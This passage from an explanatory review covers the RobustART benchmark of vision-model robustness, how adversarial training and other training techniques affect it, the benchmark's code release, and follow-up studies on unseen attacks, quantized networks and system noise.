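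| ViT-B | 35.8 | 39.1 | 51.9 |
| Swin-B | 46.7 | 42.0 | 53.3 |

Adversarial training raised the average for the ViTs and lowered it for every other family, including the Transformers Swin and XCiT. RobustART's result for ViT-B/16 therefore doesn't extend to Transformers in general. Liu and colleagues suspect that adversarial examples act as data augmentation for ViT and make up for its weak inductive bias (its design builds in few assumptions about images). This would also explain why ViT-B/16 gained clean accuracy only under RobustART's lightly augmented recipe.

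Even ViT-B improved on only four of the ten test sets. Its accuracy on artworks and cartoons rose from 32.8% to 50.7%, and it also improved on sketches, stylized images and corrupted photographs. It did worse on the other six, including ordinary photographs, the difficult photographs of ImageNet-A and objects seen from unusual viewpoints. Liu and colleagues think adversarial training makes networks rely more on shape and less on texture, which helps with drawings but not with unusual viewpoints. Their comparison is less controlled than RobustART's because they collected most of the normally trained models instead of training them.

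Adversarial training made every network much more robust to attacks. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, where normally trained networks score at or near zero, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 classified 34.1% of images correctly, ViT-B 49.7%, the CNN ConvNeXt-L 60.1% and Swin-L 62.3%. The best Transformer beat the best CNN by only 2.2 points, although Liu and colleagues concluded that adversarial training works much better on Transformers than on CNNs. The networks were also trained differently. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), which reused four of the models, reports that ViT-B/16, ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L were trained for 300 epochs with AdamW and strong augmentation, while ResNet-101 had a shorter schedule with SGD.

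The attack budget used in training also affects which attacks a network resists. Liu and colleagues compared a ResNet-152 that an earlier study had trained at 16/255 with one they trained at 4/255. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, the network trained at 16/255 scored 41.0% and the one trained at 4/255 scored 46.7%, but at 8/255 the network trained at 16/255 did better. They recommend plotting accuracy against the attack budget instead of reporting a single figure. Such a curve for RobustART's ViT-B/16 would have made it obvious that the protection it gained from training at 0.5/255 disappears at larger budgets.

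### Augmentation and pre-training

For the other techniques, Tang and colleagues mostly gave the direction of the effect in the text of the first version and left its size to charts. Mixup's blend of two images, $x_i$ and $x_j$, and their labels, $y_i$ and $y_j$, is

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j.$$

Mixup blends two training images and their labels using a random weight, while AugMix blends several randomly altered copies of a single image. Both usually made models more robust to natural noise but less robust to attacks. Mixup also improved robustness to system noise, whereas AugMix reduced it.

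Pre-training on ImageNet-21K improved robustness to natural noise but reduced WCAR and robustness to system noise. The natural-noise result is well supported by ARES-Bench, where pre-training raised the average over the ten test sets for every network that Liu and colleagues tested with and without it. ViT-L gained the most, from 35.4 to 57.4.

The evidence on whether pre-training improves robustness to attacks is mixed. Liu and colleagues found that it made ViT more robust to AutoAttack and Swin less robust, whereas it reduced WCAR in RobustART's tests, which included a ViT. The two studies used different training recipes and attacks, so it is unclear which difference explains the conflicting results.

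### Weight averaging, label smoothing and the optimizer

Weight averaging keeps a running average of the network's weights during training and uses the averaged weights in the final network. In the first version of the paper, Tang and colleagues found that it slightly reduced adversarial robustness for most architectures, with MLP-Mixer as the exception. In the fourth version, they found that it improved the adversarial robustness of CNNs. The first version's shared training recipe included weight averaging for every network, but the fourth version's did not. This change in the baseline may have caused the reversal, but a slight effect could also have changed sign by chance.

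Label smoothing improved robustness against almost all attacks and had no clear effect on natural or system noise. AdamW improved clean accuracy and robustness to every type of noise for MobileNetV3 and ShuffleNetV2, the two lightweight CNNs in the test, but it made ResNet less robust to attacks. The AdamW runs used much smaller learning rates than the SGD runs, so the optimizer wasn't the only thing that changed.

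Four techniques had no evident effect in the first version:

- Dropout switches off random units during training.
- Knowledge distillation trains a small network to imitate a larger one, here a ResNet-18 imitating a ResNet-50.
- MoCo v2 trains a network on images without labels before the usual training.
- Weight re-parameterization merges parallel branches of a trained RepVGG into single convolutions to make it faster. The merged network should compute the same function, so a difference in robustness would have been strange.

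The result for MoCo v2 doesn't necessarily apply to other self-supervised methods. MoCo v3, the successor to MoCo v2, left ResNet-50's average almost unchanged in ARES-Bench, at 34.2 against 34.1. In the same benchmark, MAE, which trains a network to fill in hidden parts of images, raised ViT-B's average from 35.8 to 48.1.

Tang and colleagues concluded that no technique works best for all architectures and all types of noise. They recommended AdamW for lightweight CNNs, weight averaging for MLP-Mixers, and adversarial training for both Transformers and MLP-Mixers. The general conclusion is sound, but the specific advice is weaker because each recommendation is based on only one or two networks of that type, and the later result on weight averaging suggests that it can help CNNs too.

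### The same techniques within adversarial training

A technique that weakens an ordinary network against attacks can strengthen an adversarially trained one. Liu and colleagues trained Swin-S adversarially and added techniques one after another:

| Adversarial training of Swin-S | Clean accuracy (%) | AutoAttack at 4/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No extra techniques | 73.9 | 48.7 |
| RandAugment added | 74.5 | 49.7 |
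| Mixup added | 76.4 | 54.9 |
| Label smoothing added | 76.9 | 55.4 |
| Weight averaging added | 76.6 | 55.6 |

Mixup contributed most, raising robust accuracy by 5.2 points, although it had lowered WCAR in RobustART's normally trained networks. Liu and colleagues attribute the gain to augmentation reducing overfitting, since adversarially trained networks easily overfit to the attacks used in training.

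The gains from weight averaging (0.2 points) and label smoothing (0.5 points) are too small to count for much, since they amount to two and five of the 1,000 test images. Weight decay lowered robust accuracy at every strength tested, to 53.7% at the strongest.

Starting from a network pre-trained on ImageNet-21K sped up the adversarial training of Swin-B but barely changed its final robust accuracy, which was 57.4% with pre-training and 57.3% without. Starting from CLIP's image encoder, which was trained to match images with captions, reduced ViT-B's robust accuracy from 49.7% to 42.8%.

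### Adversarial training on ImageNet since then

Recent results confirm that adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean images. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared the 30 adversarially trained ImageNet models on RobustBench with normally trained networks of the same or the closest standard architecture. On average, the adversarially trained models were 8.5 points less accurate on clean images. Only one did better than its counterpart, by 0.39 points, and the worst was 20.5 points behind. For some architectures, Bunzel used the accuracy from the original training recipe even though a better recipe exists, so the true drop may be larger.

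The choice of network still matters under adversarial training. In the benchmark of *EasyRobust* (2025), a toolkit for training robust vision models, ViT-S/16 beat ResNet-50 by 1.33 points on clean images and by 4.30 points under AutoAttack at 4/255. The corresponding AutoAttack gap in ARES-Bench was 9.6 points, more than twice as large, which suggests that the training recipe strongly affects this comparison too.

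Two later studies criticize RobustART's fixed settings. Liu and colleagues argue that these settings produce models well below the state of the art. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) objects to using the same hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) for every configuration. Fixed settings are a sensible way to isolate one technique, but some techniques only work if other settings change too. This may be why standard PGD training failed under the usual ViT recipe.

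*A Guide to Robust Generalization* covers a cheaper approach, which is to take a pre-trained network and train it adversarially on a smaller dataset. The study tuned the hyperparameters and compared 1,440 configurations, built from 40 pre-trained networks, two loss functions, three fine-tuning methods and six datasets. One of the loss functions was standard adversarial training. The other, TRADES, keeps clean images in the training, as RobustART's half-and-half scheme does:

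$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TRADES}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(f(x), y) + \beta\, \text{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x')\big).$$

The first term is the usual classification loss on the clean image $x$. The second measures how much the network's predictions change when the attacker replaces $x$ with $x'$, and $\beta$ sets this term's weight. TRADES did better overall, especially with large networks. CNNs with supervised pre-training on large datasets often outperformed Transformers. Networks that had already been adversarially trained were the best starting point when computing power was limited.

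## The open-source release and its later use

Tang and colleagues released a toolkit, their trained models and their results along with the paper. The toolkit has four modules, for models, training, noises and evaluation. It builds on PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks, and takes attacks from two collections, Foolbox and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. The second is known as ART but is a separate project from *RobustART*, where "ART" stands for architecture and training. The project's website offered a leaderboard and more than 100 trained models totaling over 44 GB.

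The Apache 2.0 license lets anyone use, change and redistribute the release, even commercially, provided they keep the copyright and license notices. It doesn't cover ImageNet's photographs, which users must obtain separately under terms that allow only non-commercial research and education.

The trained models are probably the most valuable part of the release, because anyone who has them can run new tests without training anything. The experiments took 20 GPU-years, equivalent to running 240 GPUs for a month, and few university groups could repeat them.

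### Running an evaluation

The README for *RobustART* explains how to test a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-O, the sets of difficult and unfamiliar photographs. The user downloads the two files of trained weights from the website and puts them in a folder, then edits a configuration file to include the names of the two models and the locations of ImageNet-A, ImageNet-O and the original ImageNet test images, which serve as the comparison for the ImageNet-O score. A short script runs the networks on the images, and the toolkit's evaluators use the predictions to compute accuracy for ImageNet-A and AUPR for ImageNet-O.

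The main obstacle to using the code today is its age. The README specifies Python 3.6.9, and Python 3.6 stopped receiving security fixes in December 2021. Current versions of PyTorch don't support Python 3.6, so a user must either install old versions of the dependencies or update the code. The training example is also written for a computing cluster, with a launch command that starts eight processes through a job scheduler.

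The instructions contain small errors too. One command creates a folder called "RobustART" and the next tries to enter "robustART", which fails on Linux, where capitals matter. The README gives two versions of the ImageNet-A and ImageNet-O evaluation, with different folder names and different programs. In the printed script, a misplaced comment separates the command from the setting that tells Python where to find the project's code. An experienced programmer could fix these quickly.

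The README lists six attack options, but the paper used nine attacks. This gap matters more to anyone who wants to check the paper's numbers. WCAR counts an image only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack, so a score from the six listed options could be higher than the published one.

### Maintenance and publication

Tang and colleagues planned to accept leaderboard submissions, add new models and extend the benchmark to object detection (finding objects and drawing boxes around them) and segmentation (labeling every pixel). There is little sign that the benchmark grew in this way. In September 2025, a project page for *RobustART* still included a promise of continued contributions, but it described only tests on ImageNet and gave 49 architectures, the same number as the January 2022 paper.

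A May 2024 copy of the README on a Chinese code-hosting platform contained even older information. It gave the number of architectures as 44, as in the first version of the paper, and repeated that version's claim about adversarial training and clean accuracy, which Tang and colleagues later dropped. The copy may have lagged behind the original, but anyone who relied on it would have learned an outdated finding.

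*RobustART* seems to have remained a preprint. In July 2024, the computer science bibliography dblp listed it only as a 2021 preprint. Its fourth version has the page header of *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence*, but the header comes with the journal's template and doesn't show acceptance. The README's link to OpenReview, a platform where conferences handle submissions and reviews, doesn't show acceptance either.

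### Who used it, and for what

In the supplement to their study of design principles, Peng and colleagues cite RobustART as a precedent, calling it the first comprehensive robustness benchmark of architectures and training techniques on variants of ImageNet. *EasyRobust* compares RobustART with other software in a feature table, which gives RobustART four ticks and EasyRobust five, though EasyRobust's developers chose the features. The introduction to *EasyRobust* groups RobustART with tools for domain generalization, meaning good performance on new kinds of images, and overlooks RobustART's tests against attacks.

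Members of the original team made the most substantial later use of RobustART, applying its methods to adversarially trained networks, compressed networks and differences between computer systems.

### Robustness to attacks not used in training

In *Exploring the Relationship between Architectural Design and Adversarially Robust Generalization*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022) asked whether the protection from adversarial training carries over to other attacks. Five of the seven authors had worked on RobustART. They presented the study at CVPR 2023, a major computer vision conference, and put the trained models on RobustART's website, the clearest addition to the collection after the original release.

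A later study adversarially trained 20 architectures with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and tested them with ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. Most of the work used CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The study followed RobustART's approach of giving every network nearly the same training, but it used AdamW for both CNNs and Transformers, which removed one weakness of the original comparison. It also measured worst-case accuracy over all test images instead of using RobustART's WCAR.

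These are some of the CIFAR-10 results, in percent:

| Network | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack (ℓ∞) | PGD (ℓ2) | PGD (ℓ1) | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVTv2 | 76.0 | 38.2 | 35.8 | 46.1 | 33.5 |
| CoAtNet | 77.7 | 39.9 | 33.8 | 42.3 | 32.2 |
| ViT | 78.8 | 38.0 | 30.9 | 39.3 | 29.2 |
| VGG | 84.3 | 41.7 | 26.8 | 31.5 | 25.3 |
| Swin | 80.4 | 41.3 | 26.6 | 30.5 | 25.0 |
| WideResNet | 89.5 | 44.1 | 22.6 | 23.7 | 20.9 |
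| ResNet | 87.9 | 45.4 | 17.5 | 15.9 | 14.3 |
| CvT | 73.8 | 33.7 | 12.8 | 9.3 | 8.8 |

PVTv2 is a Transformer that merges patches from stage to stage, and CoAtNet combines convolution with attention. ResNet beat both under AutoAttack, which used the same norm as in training, but did far worse under ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks. Liu, Tang and colleagues concluded that CNNs tend to overfit to the kind of attack used in training and that Transformers often generalize better.

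The pattern has exceptions. VGG, an old, simple CNN, slightly beat Swin. CvT, a Transformer that uses convolutions, came last of the 20. The ranking also depends on the attack budgets. Every network had its lowest score under an ℓ1 or ℓ2 attack, so smaller budgets for those attacks would give more weight to the ℓ∞ results, where CNNs did better.

To explain the differences, Liu, Tang and colleagues used Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a class of functions can fit random labels. For a set of functions $\mathcal{F}$ and $n$ training images $x_i$, it is

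$$R(\mathcal{F}) = \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\sup_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \frac{s_1 f(x_1) + s_2 f(x_2) + \dots + s_n f(x_n)}{n}\right],$$

where each $s_i$ is +1 or −1 at random. A high value means that some function in the set can match almost any labels, so good results on the training images say less about new ones. For linear classifiers under attack, an earlier result bounds the complexity by

$$R(\hat{\mathcal{F}}) \leq R(\mathcal{F}) + \varepsilon\,\Theta\,\frac{d^{\,1-1/p}}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

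Here $d$ is the number of values in an image and $\Theta$ is a limit on the size of the classifier's weights, measured by the ℓp norm. The factor containing $d$ is 1 when $p = 1$ and about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image when $p = 2$. Limiting the ℓ1 norm favors sparse weights, meaning most are close to zero. Liu, Tang and colleagues found that PVTv2 and CoAtNet had especially sparse weights and that CoAtNet's attention layers were sparser than its convolutions. They argued that attention makes Transformers sparse and that sparsity helps them resist new attacks.

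The theory fits the results poorly. The term with $d$ describes ℓ∞ attacks, which lower a linear classifier's score for the correct label by up to $\varepsilon$ times the ℓ1 norm of its weights. But the Transformers' advantage appeared under ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks.

Their experiments also suggest that sparsity and attention explain only part of the gap. Adding a penalty that made ResNet's weights sparser raised its worst-case accuracy by only about 2 points, while ResNet trailed some Transformers by 10 to 20. A CoAtNet with convolutions in all four stages scored 27.6%, nearly twice ResNet's 14.3%. The score was 26.7% with attention in one stage and only 30.3% with attention in three.

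Patch size had a larger effect. Reducing the width of PVTv2's patches from four pixels to one raised its clean accuracy from 76.0% to 87.5% but cut its worst-case accuracy from 33.5% to 21.1%. Smaller patches made the Transformer behave more like a CNN, more accurate on clean images and under ℓ∞ attacks but less accurate under the other attacks.

On the full ImageNet, Liu, Tang and colleagues compared only two networks. ViT had a worst-case accuracy of 24.8% and ResNet 20.1%, a much smaller gap than on CIFAR-10.

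The study also weakens the case for RobustART's advice to train Transformers and MLP-Mixers adversarially. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, adversarial training lowered the accuracy of all 20 networks, including ViT (from 77.1% to 71.9%) and MLP-Mixer (from 70.7% to 57.1%). CNNs still scored highest on this test, but some Transformers outperformed them on corrupted ImageNette images.

### Quantized models

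Phones and other small devices often run quantized networks, which store numbers with fewer bits to save memory and time. Quantization divides a number $r$ by a step size $S$, rounds the result to an integer and shifts it by a constant $Z$. Reversing the calculation recovers only an approximation:

$$Q(r) = \text{Int}(r/S) - Z, \qquad r' = S\,(Q(r) + Z).$$

With $S = 0.1$ and $Z = 0$, a weight of 0.234 becomes the integer 2 and comes back as 0.2.

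In *RobustMQ*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested how quantization affects robustness. Aishan Liu and Xianglong Liu worked on both this study and RobustART. The team used RobustART's three types of noise and tested attacks at three budgets. They applied three quantization methods to four CNNs at 2, 4, 6 and 8 bits, retraining each network to adapt it to the lower precision. Twelve of the 48 quantized networks failed to train properly, nine of them at 2 bits.

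ResNet-50 with a method called PACT gives a typical picture:

| ResNet-50 | 4 bits | 6 bits | 8 bits | 32 bits (not quantized) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy (%) | 76.8 | 77.0 | 77.1 | 76.6 |
| WCAR, small budget (%) | 13.7 | 7.8 | 6.2 | 3.0 |
| Accuracy on ImageNet-C (%) | 38.5 | 39.6 | 39.6 | 40.4 |
| Flip probability on ImageNet-P (%) | 13.9 | 10.1 | 8.2 | 7.2 |

Quantizing the network to fewer bits made it more robust to very small attacks and less robust to natural noise, with almost no change in clean accuracy. At the medium and large attack budgets, scores fell almost to zero. Xiao and colleagues also found that quantized networks were less robust to system noise.

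The gain against attacks may be smaller than it looks. Rounding turns a smooth function into steps, and the gradient is zero on the flat part of each step. An attack that relies on gradients can then have no useful direction to follow, so it misses a harmful alteration that exists. AutoAttack gives some protection against this problem because it includes Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients.

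The WCAR figures aren't directly comparable with RobustART's, because Xiao and colleagues define the score as a share of all images, not just the correctly classified ones. Their table doesn't support their claim that the results agree with RobustART's on architecture, with MobileNetV2 the most robust to attacks, followed by RegNetX and then ResNet. Without quantization, MobileNetV2 had the lowest WCAR of the four networks, at 0.3%, and ResNet-50 had the highest. With 4-bit quantization, the claimed order holds if the ResNet is ResNet-18, but not if it is ResNet-50. Their finding that ResNet-50 is more robust than the smaller ResNet-18 is much better supported and agrees with RobustART.

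### System noise beyond image loading

The only system noise RobustART tested came from differences in how software decodes and resizes images. *SysNoise* (2023), whose corresponding author, Yan Wang, also worked on RobustART, studies system noise in the rest of the process. A developer might train a network on Nvidia hardware and deploy it on a Huawei chip that decodes images differently, stores colors in another format and calculates with fewer bits. The effects of these small changes can add up.

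The study covers three stages:

- **Before the network:** four decoders, 11 resizing methods and conversion between color formats.
- **Inside the network:** numerical precision, the method for enlarging intermediate results, and whether a pooling layer rounds its output size up or down.
- **After the network:** small differences in how object detectors calculate the boxes around objects.

The researchers tested more than 20 vision models on classification, detection and segmentation, and OPT, a language model, on four datasets. They measured how much performance fell when the system changed, which is easier to interpret than RobustART's standard deviation. System noise lowered classification accuracy by up to 9.97 points and the standard detection score by up to 10.67. In their tests of numerical precision, they deliberately left out the retraining that Xiao and colleagues used, so the results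 show what happens when a developer converts a network without retraining it.

Larger models within a family tended to lose less accuracy, which matches RobustART's results for most families. Data augmentation and adversarial training helped little. *SysNoise* also extended this work to detection and segmentation, as Tang and colleagues had planned to do with RobustART, but it covered only system noise and was a separate benchmark with its own code and website.
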